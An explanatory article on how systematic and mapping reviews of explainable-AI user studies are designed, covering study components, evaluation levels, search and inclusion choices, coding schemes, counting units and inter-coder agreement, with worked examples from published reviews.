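# Systematic reviews of how explainable-AI user studies are designed

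## What an explainable-AI user study is and what a mapping review does

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. For example, when a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, an XAI method might give a short credit history as the main reason. Researchers examine whether such reasons help anyone by running user studies, in which people use or judge an AI system or its explanations and the researchers record what they do and think. Other researchers collect these studies in systematic reviews. Many reviewers look at the studies' designs before their results, because a finding about students acting as lenders may not apply to loan officers.

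### The parts of a user study

Suppose a researcher shows 200 people 40 old loan applications each, for which the bank already knows who repaid. For each application, an AI recommends approval or rejection, and the participant makes the final decision. Half of the participants, picked at random, also see a line under the advice: "Main reasons: two missed payments, low income for a loan of this size." Afterwards, the researcher counts how many applications each person judged correctly and asks everyone how much they trusted the AI.

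Reviewers break an explainable-AI user study down into a task, participants, an AI, an explanation, a comparison condition and an outcome, though their labels vary. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) recorded the models, explanation techniques, experimental designs, participants and measures in 97 papers from five years of conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) coded explanation properties, user characteristics and system conditions instead.

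Each part limits what the researcher can conclude. The task here is deciding on a loan. If the researcher had instead asked participants to guess what the AI would recommend, that would be a proxy task, one that stands in for the real use. Participants might get good at guessing the AI's recommendations without getting better at lending. They could be loan officers or lay participants from a crowdsourcing platform. The AI could be a working model or a simulated AI, whose outputs the researchers script. Its accuracy also matters. If its advice is right in 38 of the 40 cases, anyone who copies it scores 95%, which leaves an explanation almost no room to improve decisions. The explanation might be a list of reasons, a heatmap over an image or a few similar past applicants.

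In the comparison condition, participants see the AI's advice without reasons, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the explanation rather than the advice. To separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of merely having one, the study also needs a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the AI's reasons ("The system considered the details of this application"). *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies and found that most lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. A weak comparison can also make a method look better than it is. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports evaluations that compared the new explanation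 with one containing grammatical errors or logical flaws.

The outcome in the loan study is twofold, correct decisions and stated trust, and the two need not move together.

*CoAX* (2026) is a published experiment with the same basic parts. In it, 335 people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific tried to predict an AI's decisions, which makes the task a proxy task. Each person was assigned one of two kinds of explanation or none. After training trials with feedback, participants made predictions both with and without the explanation on screen, so the researchers could compare groups and also compare each person's predictions under the two conditions. Participants had only a one-in-seven chance of being assigned to the no-explanation condition, so the comparison group was small. The researchers also excluded another 165 people, about a third of everyone they recruited, for failing a comprehension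 screening, so the results describe people who already understood the interface.

Reviewers can only record what the original papers report. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues urged XAI researchers to describe participants, instructions, procedures, tasks, measures and control conditions as experimental psychologists do. Researchers do not always follow this advice. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with human evaluations, of which 13 did not give the number of participants and three gave only an approximate number. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists missing participant characteristics, unclear procedures and unspecified measures among the common faults of the user studies it covers.

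### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers can also evaluate an explanation without showing it to anyone. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations into three levels that reviewers still use.

In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. In the loan example, loan officers would decide on applications at the bank. As a demanding baseline for such experiments, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task.

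A human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the real task but simplifies it so that lay people can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what an applicant would have to change to get a different answer. They might also predict the model's output from a loan application and an explanation, whether or not that output is right (forward simulation, the task in *CoAX*). The invented loan study belongs at this level if its participants are lay people.

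Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, so user studies occur only at the application-grounded and human-grounded levels. Researchers instead compute a formal quantity, such as the number of reasons in an explanation, or delete the supposedly decisive feature from the input and check whether the model's output changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the phrase "proxy tasks" for the functionally-grounded level, where the proxy is a formula. But in the literature on user studies, and as used above, a proxy task is something that a participant does.

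Computed measures are inexpensive, and Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected several other arguments for them in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. People tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method can score badly in a user study for faithfully reporting what a strange model is doing. If the loan model relies on the applicant's postcode, for example, a correct explanation will look like a bad one. Small changes of settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any group of participants could work through. The main reply, from Rong and colleagues, is that automated measures are not guaranteed to reflect what people prefer. Both points seem right, and they concern different properties. Computation is largely suited to assessing whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but not whether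 it is useful to a person.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally-grounded evaluation was most appropriate for classes of models that experiments with people had already validated, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical. In practice, it is the dominant approach in the XAI literature, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

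The levels also describe user studies only coarsely, because the two human levels each pair one kind of participant with one kind of task. A study in which students decide on full, realistic loan files has lay participants but not a simplified task, so it fits neither level well. Recording the task and the participants separately avoids this problem.

### Three kinds of review and their questions

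In a narrative survey, an expert discusses works chosen for their relevance. Mueller and colleagues wrote one for the XAI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It covers philosophy, psychology and the history of expert systems, and they called it "necessarily selective". Readers can learn from such a survey which ideas about explanation exist and how they connect, but not how common anything is, because the survey doesn't select works by a rule that somebody else could repeat.

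A mapping review shows how much research exists on a broad topic and which parts of the topic it covers. Campbell, Tricco and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)*, describe it as a systematic way to catalogue that research, in which reviewers search by a stated method, apply predetermined codes, and extract mostly descriptive information. A mapping review of loan studies could show how many used loan officers as participants, how many included a group without explanations, and which combinations nobody has tried. It would not show whether explanations improve lending. According to *Clarifying differences between reviews within evidence ecosystems*, such a map is useful for finding where a synthesis of results would be worthwhile and where new studies would be.

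The synthesis may be a meta-analysis, which estimates how large an effect is and how much it varies between studies. Suppose participants with explanations judged 30 of the 40 applications correctly on average and those without judged 28 correctly, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. The difference divided by the standard deviation is (30 − 28) / 4 = 0.5. The same calculation works for a study of medical diagnoses with a different scoring scale, and the meta-analyst averages the results, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Whether the average is meaningful depends on how similar the studies were in task, participants and other design features, which readers can check in a map of the designs.

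What a published review is called doesn't reliably show what kind of review it is. Campbell and colleagues found "mapping review" and "scoping review" used both as synonyms and as names for different things. They proposed that scoping reviewers may build their categories as they read, while mapping reviewers fix them beforehand. The protocol of a later expert survey on methods, *Prioritising methodological research questions for scoping reviews, mapping reviews*, still treats the definition of a mapping review as unsettled. XAI reviews are usually called "surveys" or "systematic reviews". Rong and colleagues call their work a survey, but it is a mapping review in most respects because they searched systematically and coded study designs. It also summarizes the studies' findings.

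### How many XAI papers test with people

Rong and colleagues, citing Nauta and colleagues, write that only about 20% of XAI evaluation projects consider human subjects. Suh and colleagues put the share at 0.7%. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives a share between these two. The three shares have very different denominators.

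| Count | Papers in the denominator | Period | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce an XAI method, from 12 AI conferences | 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints in the Scopus database with XAI terms in the title or abstract | the decade before the 2025 publication | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers mainly about explainability, from three machine-learning conferences | 2023–2024 | 11% |

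The 22% is a share of papers that propose a new method, not of evaluation projects. A third of those papers evaluated their method only with hand-picked examples. Of the rest, roughly one in three included a user study. User studies with experts were much rarer. Nauta and colleagues classed 23% of the user studies as application-grounded, or about 16 papers, which is 5% of the 312.

Suh and colleagues' denominator includes nearly every paper that mentions explainable or interpretable AI in its title or abstract, even papers that propose no method and so have nothing of their own to test. They excluded review articles, workshop papers and papers not in English. Their numerator is narrow because they read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained certain phrases, such as "user" or "human" shortly before "evaluation", "experiment", "test" or "feedback". Nauta and colleagues read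 the main text of every included paper, so they could find user studies that the abstract didn't mention. Suh and colleagues' phrases did not include "user study" or "participant", so their search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 60 participants" unless its title or abstract also contained one of the listed phrases. The 128 papers are therefore a minimum, and the search does not fully support the claim in their paper's title.

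It is unclear how far off the figure is. Pičulin and colleagues collected 607 papers, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. That would be 3.3% of the same 18,254 papers, but the comparison is rough because the two teams built their collections separately. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. For the share to reach 22%, about 4,000 of the papers would need to contain user studies. Missed phrases probably cannot account for that many, so much of the gap must come from what each team counted as an XAI paper.

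Differences between the samples explain part of the drop in user studies, from the steady share of around 20% that Nauta and colleagues found for several years up to 2020 to 11% in the newer papers. One difference is again the denominator, since only 77% of the 617 newer papers proposed new methods. But even if those papers contained every user study, the share among them would be 14%. The conferences and topics also differ. Of the newer papers, 19% deal with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, where the goal is often to understand the model and there is no end user who needs an explanation. Suh and colleagues accept that such work may not need a user study but think it is a small minority of the field, though it may not be so small at these three conferences.

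The count also depends on a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That averages about one check per question, so the answers on user studies were checked too little to tell whether the true figure is 11%, 8% or 15%.

Neither Nauta and colleagues nor Moshkovitz and colleagues searched human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. Their percentages both indicate that user studies are the exception among researchers who publish at AI conferences, but neither percentage represents XAI research as a whole.

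## Choosing the studies and coding them

Nauta et al. and Moshkovitz et al. looked for user studies in a literature where most papers don't contain one. Reviewers who want to describe how researchers design such studies collect only papers that do. They settle on a question, choose databases or conferences to search, write a query, set inclusion rules and screen the results. The remaining papers form the review's corpus, which the reviewers then code by assigning each study to categories according to written rules. Any of these steps can shift the percentages they report.

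### Questions and sources

In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed experiments in which people make decisions with help from an AI. Explanations are only one form of help, so the survey can include studies without them. In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) examined how researchers find out whether an explanation is meaningful to its user. In *User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori (2024) looked at evaluation methods in studies with human subjects. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) aimed to derive design goals for people with different levels of AI expertise.

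Other reviews have a narrower scope. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers medicine, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* covers information systems, including older technology such as search engines that explain their results. Two reviews from April 2026 deal with reliance on AI advice. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the decision tasks in this research are realistic. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examines how researchers measure appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice.

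| Review | Published | Period searched | Sources | Main inclusion rule | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 2021, again in 2023 | 2018–2021 | Seven conferences, plus reference lists and citing papers | People make a decision with AI help | "Over 80" or "over 100" papers |
| Rong and colleagues | 2022 | Five years | Nine conferences | People assess an explainable model or technique | 97 papers |
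| Al-Ansari and colleagues | July 2024 | 2018–2023 | Four databases | XAI evaluation with human subjects | 101 studies |
| Kim and colleagues | October 2024 | After 2000, to November 2023 | Five databases | Decision support from text or tables, with at least two conditions | 73 papers, 77 studies |
| Healthcare review | June 2025 | Any year to May 2024 | Five databases | Working AI, participants with relevant knowledge | 82 studies |
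| Interactive information systems | July 2025 | Any year to January 2024 | Eight databases | Real users, findings on explainability in a system's design | 100 articles, 121 studies |
| Mangold and colleagues | October 2025 | 2016–2023 | ACM and IEEE libraries | XAI system, human-centred measures | 65 papers |
| Raees and colleagues | April 2026 | No dates in the abstract | HCI research | Reliance on AI advice | 56 studies |
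| Raees and Papangelis | April 2026 | 2018–2025 | Scopus and ACM library | Objective measure of appropriate reliance | 22 papers |

Lai and colleagues mention over 100 papers in their abstract, but in their method section they describe starting with over 130 and removing out-of-scope papers until "over 80" were left. They don't explain the difference. The smaller number is the safer denominator because it refers to the papers they went on to code. They published the review in 2023 with a new subtitle, as *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The figure of 56 studies for Raees and colleagues comes second-hand from CHI 2026 map's *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a third-party summary that quotes the paper.

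A recent review can have a fairly old corpus. The searches for all three 2025 reviews in the table ended by May 2024, and Mangold and colleagues' search was 21 months old when their review appeared. The three reviews still include about two years of newer studies than the 2021 and 2022 reviews, and two of them draw on a much wider range of sources. Going by the known dates, only Raees and Papangelis cover studies from 2025.

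The choice of sources favours certain kinds of work. Rong and colleagues searched four conferences on human-computer interaction (CHI, IUI, UIST and CSCW), FAccT and four AI conferences. Lai and colleagues searched CHI, IUI, CSCW, FAccT and three conferences on language processing. They skipped general AI conferences such as NeurIPS because few papers there report experiments with people, and chose language processing because they knew the field well enough to go through every paper. Searching selected conferences is a quick way to find many user studies, but it meant that Rong and colleagues' corpus could not include studies from medical journals. Lai and colleagues could include such a study only if they already knew it or found it through a citation.

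Such lists can miss many studies, as the healthcare review illustrates. Its reviewers searched five databases, including PubMed for medical journals, and 56 of their 82 papers were journal articles. No conference supplied more than three papers. CHI and IUI supplied three each, so a search limited to those two conferences would have found only 7% of the corpus.

A review that searches a general database can still favor computing venues. Raees and Papangelis began with Scopus, which covers many disciplines, and noticed that much of the relevant work had appeared at venues of the ACM, the computing society that runs CHI and IUI. They then searched the ACM's library too, which probably added mainly papers of the kind they already had. Mangold and colleagues searched only the ACM and IEEE libraries, and 8 of their 65 papers (12%) are about healthcare. Kim and colleagues also searched PubMed,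 and healthcare is the most common domain in their review, at 16 of 73 papers (22%). The two teams also used different queries and rules, so the sources may explain only part of the gap.

### Keywords

Reviewers can't read everything in a database, so they search for words that authors happen to use. Kim and colleagues describe several rounds of trial and error with their search terms. Searching for "users" returned too few papers, and "evaluation" returned too many. They finally required abstracts to contain a term for explainable AI together with "meaningful", "understandable", "interpretable" or a word beginning with "trust".

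Kim and colleagues found that researchers evaluated trust in the AI system most often, in 46 of 77 studies (60%), followed by understanding of the system, in 31. They admit that their keywords skewed the sample towards these properties. The 60% therefore describes studies with such words in their abstracts, and it is hard to say how far it overstates the share among user studies in general. If researchers measured only the accuracy of decisions and described only that in their abstract, the query would probably have missed their study.

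Mangold and colleagues used a much longer query, which required at least one term from each of eight groups. One group consisted of "cognitive load", "trust" and "engagement". The bias towards trust is probably milder here because they searched full texts, where a passing mention is enough. They kept 14% of the 452 papers their query returned, while the healthcare reviewers kept 1% of the 8,226 records they screened. A high yield saves a lot of reading, but it doesn't show how many suitable papers the query missed.

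The healthcare reviewers deliberately accepted the low yield. They left medical terms out of their query because abstracts of interdisciplinary papers are written for several audiences and may not stress the medical side. They checked the full texts for healthcare applications and discarded 967 papers on other topics.

Searching for "explainable AI" can miss older work, because researchers studied explanations from computers long before the term became common. Only three of the 1,655 distinct papers that Kim and colleagues found appeared before 2018, and none of those survived screening. They infer that evaluating XAI with users is relatively recent. That is true of work under this name, but their query was poorly suited to finding older work, such as research on the explanations of expert systems. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* partly corrects for this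 with search terms such as "information retrieval" and "recommendation", and its second search added "interpretability" and "scrutability" as alternatives to "explainability".

### Inclusion rules and screening

Reviewers usually screen titles and abstracts first, then full texts. Kim and colleagues screened 1,655 abstracts, scanned 885 full texts for a user study, read 149 papers in detail, and kept 73. At every stage, reviewers apply inclusion rules that follow from their research question, and these rules can determine the answer to a different question before anyone codes a paper.

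Kim and colleagues included studies with simulated AI because such studies still show which explanations people prefer. The healthcare reviewers excluded them because real models and real explanation methods have limitations that a designer has to work around. Both reasons are sound, but the exclusion means that the share of studies with simulated AI in the healthcare review is necessarily zero, even though the reviewers had found 19 of them among the 274 healthcare papers that reached the last stage.

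The healthcare reviewers also removed 18 papers because the participants had no relevant knowledge, for example people without medical training who judged predictions of breast cancer. They report that 75 of the 82 remaining studies (91%) involved people with formal medical knowledge. If the 18 papers had stayed in, the share would have been 75%, which is a better estimate of how often medical XAI researchers test with people who have that knowledge. The 91% figure describes only the studies that these reviewers considered suitable.

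Kim and colleagues included only studies with at least two conditions, such as an explanation and no explanation, or two types of explanation. Their corpus therefore cannot show how many researchers test a single explanation without a comparison, a fault that Pičulin and colleagues found widespread. Kim and colleagues also excluded image data because they considered its explanations too different to treat together with the rest. This is a large omission in medicine, since 27 of the 82 studies in the healthcare review use images.

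Poorly reported studies can disappear from a corpus in the same way. The healthcare reviewers dropped 19 papers because their descriptions of the user study lacked necessary details. Mangold and colleagues dropped papers that did not report their evaluation measures. They still criticise a lack of documentation in the 65 papers they kept, so the problem is presumably worse in the wider literature.

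Lai and colleagues required a decision-making task, so they excluded studies in which people debug or improve a model, create something with an AI, or play games. Rong and colleagues had no such rule, and 15 of the 97 papers they reviewed are about using explanations to detect undesired behaviour in a model, such as discrimination. Lai and colleagues would presumably count many of these as debugging.

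The same criterion only partly excluded recommender systems, even though picking a film is a different activity from deciding on bail. Lai and colleagues list music and movie recommendation among their leisure tasks but cite just three papers for them, whereas Rong and colleagues name recommender systems as an area where XAI is spreading faster than elsewhere. The exclusion of games was not strict either, because Lai and colleagues' list includes chess and the trivia game Quizbowl. Presumably they kept a game when they saw the player's move as a decision made with AI advice. Another team could easily have applied the same written rule differently.

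Two reviews of nearly the same subject can differ on what is typical. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies of clinical decision support, most often in critical care (10 studies) and radiology (7). In the healthcare review, radiology for cancer is the most common area of decision support, ahead of emergency medicine. The labels don't match exactly, which may explain some of the difference, but neither ranking seems reliable enough for a newcomer to judge where most of the work is.

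Raees and Papangelis applied the strictest filter in the table, reducing 729 search results to 22 papers. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind after its advice, because these measures do not capture whether the reliance was appropriate. This makes sense for a comparison of measures, but it means the 22 papers are not a sound basis for estimating how common such measures are in reliance research.

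### The coding sheet

After screening, the reviewers need a list of features to record and a definition for each category. Kim and colleagues took most of their categories from earlier reviews and adapted them to what they found. Mangold and colleagues built theirs from the papers as they read, and dropped any concept that occurred in fewer than five of the 65 papers (about 8%). Readers therefore need the appendix, which lists the excluded concepts, to tell a rare design from one that nobody has tried. Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann (2024), in *Taxonomy of Reliance on AI*, combined the two approaches by starting from existing reviews and then refining their categories on 15 experiments drawn at random from the 55 in their corpus.

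Reviews can define similarly named categories differently. Mangold and colleagues divide participants into domain experts and lay users, and give video game players as an example of domain experts. Kim and colleagues separate people who would really use the system from those who would not, and divide the first group into experts and lay people. They count online chess players as lay people. A study in which experienced players test an AI for their own game could therefore be coded as using experts in one review and lay people in the other.

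Coders also need a rule for papers that are vague or use their own vocabulary. The healthcare reviewers ignored the names researchers gave their measures and read the questionnaire items, where available, to see what each one measured. When a paper mentioned only a "medical expert", they recorded formal medical training but not practical experience. This cautious rule may undercount experienced clinicians.

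The difficulties are easier to see in a single paper. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether evaluations with a proxy task lead to the same conclusions as evaluations with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI gave either an inductive explanation, which showed four photographs of meals it considered similar, or a deductive one, which listed the main ingredients it had recognized. The paper contains two online experiments and a smaller think-aloud study.

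| Feature | Proxy-task experiment | Decision-task experiment | Think-aloud study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's task | Predict the AI's answer, knowing the true fat content | Judge the fat content with the AI's advice | Same as in the decision experiment |
| Participants | 183 kept of 200, from Amazon Mechanical Turk | 102 kept of 113, from Amazon Mechanical Turk | 11, mostly graduate students |
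| AI | Simulated, 75% accurate | Same simulated AI | Same simulated AI |
| Explanation | Everyone saw both types | 65 people saw both types | Everyone saw both types |
| Comparison groups | None | 19 people with advice only, 18 without AI | None |
| Outcomes | Correct predictions, trust, mental demand, preference | Correct decisions, trust, understanding, helpfulness, preference | Comments and interviews |

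In the proxy task, people predicted the AI equally well with both types of explanation (64% correct). They trusted the AI slightly more with inductive explanations (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% preferred them. In the decision task, by contrast, people trusted the AI more with deductive explanations (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred the AI that gave them.

Yet when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 63% of cases with inductive explanations but in only 48% with deductive ones. When the AI was right, the difference was small and not statistically significant. A researcher who had relied on stated trust and preference in the decision task would have picked the deductive explanations, which protected people less from the AI's mistakes.

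Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people who have to make a decision can ignore them. The think-aloud study offers some support, though it is only suggestive because it had 11 participants. They did the decision task, but 8 of them preferred inductive explanations, as in the proxy experiment, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention.

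The comparison between the two online experiments is also weaker than a randomized one. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the proxy or the decision task, paid $2 for one and $5 for the other, and worded the explanations slightly differently. They report that repetitions of both experiments gave the same main results, which makes a chance result less likely but does not remove these differences. The paper gives reviewers a strong reason to record the type of task separately, even if it does not prove that the task alone caused the reversal.

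Some cells of the coding sheet are open to dispute. Buçinca and colleagues call their decision task application-grounded because an AI for nutrition is meant for ordinary people. Doshi-Velez and Kim reserved that level for domain experts, and none took part, so a coder who follows their wording would record a human-grounded evaluation. The deductive explanation is also hard to code. Under the healthcare reviewers' scheme, deductive explanations count as rule-based, but a list of ingredients contains no explicit rule, and Mangold and colleagues would probably call it feature-based because it names the features behind the output.

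The reviews also differ in whether they would include the paper. The healthcare reviewers would exclude it because the AI is simulated. Kim and colleagues would not exclude it for that reason, but it is unclear whether their exclusion of image data would apply, because the inputs are photographs but the explanations are not the heatmaps mentioned in the rule. Lai and colleagues list a similar task, estimating the nutritional value of a dish from a picture, among those that fit none of their main domains.

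### Papers, studies or conditions

The number of entries this paper gets depends on what the reviewer counts. It has three studies, or five with the repetitions, and eight combinations of task and condition: two in the proxy experiment, four in the decision experiment (no AI, advice only, and advice with each type of explanation) and two in the think-aloud study. A reviewer who counts papers has to code it as using both a proxy task and a decision task, so the category percentages can add up to more than 100%. Counting studies instead allows a single task code for each one.

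Mangold and colleagues coded only the final evaluation in each paper, to avoid counting early tests of prototypes. The rule works for that purpose, but a coder who applied it literally to Buçinca and colleagues' paper would record only the think-aloud study with 11 people and omit both experiments.

Whether a review counts articles or studies matters most when articles with several studies differ from the rest. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* covers 100 articles containing 121 user studies. Seventeen of the articles contain more than one study, and together they account for 38 of the 121. Suppose all 38 used lay participants, perhaps because online experiments are easy to repeat, and 40 of the other 83 studies did too. Then 57% of the articles but 64% of the studies would have lay participants. Kim and colleagues' percentages depend less on this choice because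 their 73 papers contain only 77 studies.

The best unit to count depends on the question. It makes sense to count papers when asking what a typical research team does, and studies when asking which designs researchers have tried. Conditions are the natural unit for comparing types of explanation, but conditions within one study share participants, task and AI, so ten conditions from one study provide much less evidence than ten from separate studies. This dependence becomes a statistical problem when reviewers pool the results.

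A similar problem can occur within a single experiment. Buçinca and colleagues report that people with explanations were correct more often than people with advice alone (74% against 68%, p = 0.02). The two groups together had 84 members, who gave 24 answers each, 2,016 in total. The test's 2,014 degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers treated every answer as an independent observation. But answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the evidence for this difference is probably weaker than the p-value implies. Their comparison of the two explanation types when the AI was wrong does not have this weakness, because it treats each of the 65 people as one observation.

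Reviewers don't always make clear whether they are counting studies or groups of participants. The healthcare reviewers do, reporting 116 groups in 82 studies, which is useful because 30 of the studies compared groups such as residents and specialists. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, however, divides 22 studies into 4 with people who had no knowledge of AI, 12 with novices and 27 with experts, which adds up to 43. The cause could be a typing error or a count of groups instead of studies, but the breakdown is unusable as printed.

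### Agreement between coders

If two people code the same studies independently, they can measure how often their codes match, but this raw agreement is misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders label the participants in 50 studies as "lay" or "not lay" and agree on 44, a raw agreement of 0.88. Each coder labels 80% of the studies "lay". If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "lay" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the studies and "not lay" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, giving a chance agreement of 0.68.

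Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest amount of agreement beyond chance that was possible:

κ = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.20 / 0.32 ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the labels were split evenly between the categories, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 44 matches would give a kappa of 0.76.

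The lower value reflects a real weakness. Each coder labelled 40 studies "lay" and 10 "not lay". Since their raw agreement was 88%, they must have agreed on 37 "lay" studies and 7 "not lay" studies, with three disagreements in each direction. Thirteen studies had expert participants according to at least one coder, but the coders agreed on only 7 of them. A list of the studies with experts would therefore be rather unreliable, despite the high raw agreement.

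Among the reviews whose procedures are described here, only the healthcare reviewers report an agreement coefficient, and only for screening. Four people screened titles and abstracts and discussed their disagreements until Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two coders, exceeded 0.8. One of them then screened the rest alone and passed doubtful papers on to the next stage. The kappa shows that the four had learned to apply the rules alike, but not how consistently one person applied those rules to thousands of further records. For the coding itself, three researchers met regularly and settled differences by consensus, but they published no agreement figure.

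The other teams varied in how much checking they did:

- Mangold and colleagues had two raters who read and rated the papers independently and then agreed on the final codes. One of them made a last check for errors.
- For *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, three researchers each extracted the data from a third of the papers and cross-checked one another's work.
- Lai and colleagues had one author extract the information. All of them then took part in merging and grouping the codes until they reached consensus.
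- Kim and colleagues screened abstracts in pairs, with neither person seeing the other's decision, but only one person extracted the data from each paper.
- Raees and Papangelis discussed which papers to include, and the first author coded them.

Rong and colleagues describe how they selected papers, but they don't name coders or give an agreement figure. Neither Al-Ansari and colleagues nor Raees and colleagues mention coders in their abstracts.

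Two people who discuss a difficult paper will probably make fewer mistakes than one, so consensus is a reasonable way to settle the final codes. But readers can't tell which categories were hard to apply unless the coders also publish how often they disagreed before the discussion. The number of participants is easy to copy from a paper, but coders have to judge whether a task is realistic or whether a questionnaire item measures trust or satisfaction. Reviewers usually report both kinds of result with the same apparent precision.

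Such judgements matter more in small corpora. Changing one paper's code shifts a share by 4.5 percentage points in Raees and Papangelis's corpus of 22 papers, compared with about one point in a corpus of 97. Raees and Papangelis posted their protocol and coding in a public repository, so another researcher could recode the papers and calculate the missing kappa.

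## Recording the task: domain, stakes and difficulty

Reviewers usually code the task early, because the task limits how far the results apply. If participants count jellybeans in a photograph, we may learn little from their behaviour about judges who set bail. The domain, such as medicine or finance, is easy to identify from a paper but only roughly indicates what participants had to do. Some reviewers therefore also record the task's stakes, complexity and required expertise.

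### Nine groups of tasks

Lai and colleagues' survey covers 2018 to 2021 and sorts decision tasks into nine groups, mostly by area of application. The last column below counts the different papers they cite for each group. The column adds up to 88, although there are 73 papers, because some papers appear in several groups.

| Group | Examples of tasks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Law and civic life | Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend (recidivism), assessing the risk of child maltreatment | 12 |
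| Medicine and healthcare | Diagnosing a balance disorder, annotating clinical notes | 8 |
| Finance and business | Predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, approving loans | 15 |
| Education | Forecasting grades, admitting students | 7 |
| Leisure | Choosing music, playing chess | 13 |
| Professional | Deciding on a promotion, scheduling meetings | 6 |
| Artificial | Choosing medicine for aliens, counting jellybeans in a picture | 9 |
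| Generic | Recognizing objects in images, judging whether a review is positive | 6 |
| Others | Spotting fake hotel reviews, estimating the nutritional value of a meal | 12 |

Researchers make up artificial tasks to explore a specific question. In some, participants predict which food an alien will prefer or which treatment suits its symptoms. Generic tasks have no particular application and often come from benchmarks that test how well AI models imitate human abilities.

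Tasks with the same label can differ a lot. In some recidivism studies, participants give a yes-or-no prediction of whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. In others, they estimate the likelihood of a new crime or a missed court date on a scale from 0% to 100%, or choose among four possible outcomes of bail. Lai and colleagues suspect that the percentage scale makes it harder for people to use the AI's output. They also warn against generalizing within a domain, since medicine includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating notes.

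### Four characteristics

Lai and colleagues propose four characteristics that may be more useful than the domain for comparing studies.

The first characteristic is risk, meaning what is at stake in the decision. They expect risk to affect trust and reliance in particular, citing Jacovi et al.'s argument that researchers can study trust only where people are vulnerable. The second is required expertise, which ranges from none to years of medical training and often goes together with risk. The third is subjectivity. The quality of a song recommendation depends on the listener, unlike whether a borrower repaid a loan, which has a correct answer.

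The last characteristic is the source of the correct answers. In an emulation task, they come from people, such as volunteers who labelled photographs of horses, so human performance is the upper limit for the AI. In a discovery task, they come from a social or biological process, and the AI may find patterns that people miss. For example, people who try to spot fake hotel reviews do little better than chance, so a model has a lot of room to do better. Whether a task needs expertise is a separate question. A doctor needs training to check a heart rate against a medical standard, but Lai and colleagues count this as emulation because people set the standard.

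By these definitions, two of the tasks in their survey differ on every characteristic:

| Characteristic | Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again | Judging whether an online comment is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | High, since the defendant may lose their freedom | Lower, since the usual harm is a wrongly removed or tolerated comment |
| Required expertise | Knowledge of the justice system | None |
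| Subjectivity | Objective, since records show whether an arrest followed | Subjective, since readers disagree |
| Role of the AI | Discovery | Emulation |

The entries are debatable. Participants in the toxicity study had to predict what a group of other readers had agreed on, so the task had a correct answer and another coder could reasonably call it objective. Lai and colleagues note that most studies use objective tasks, because researchers mainly want to know whether AI improves performance, which they can't score without correct answers.

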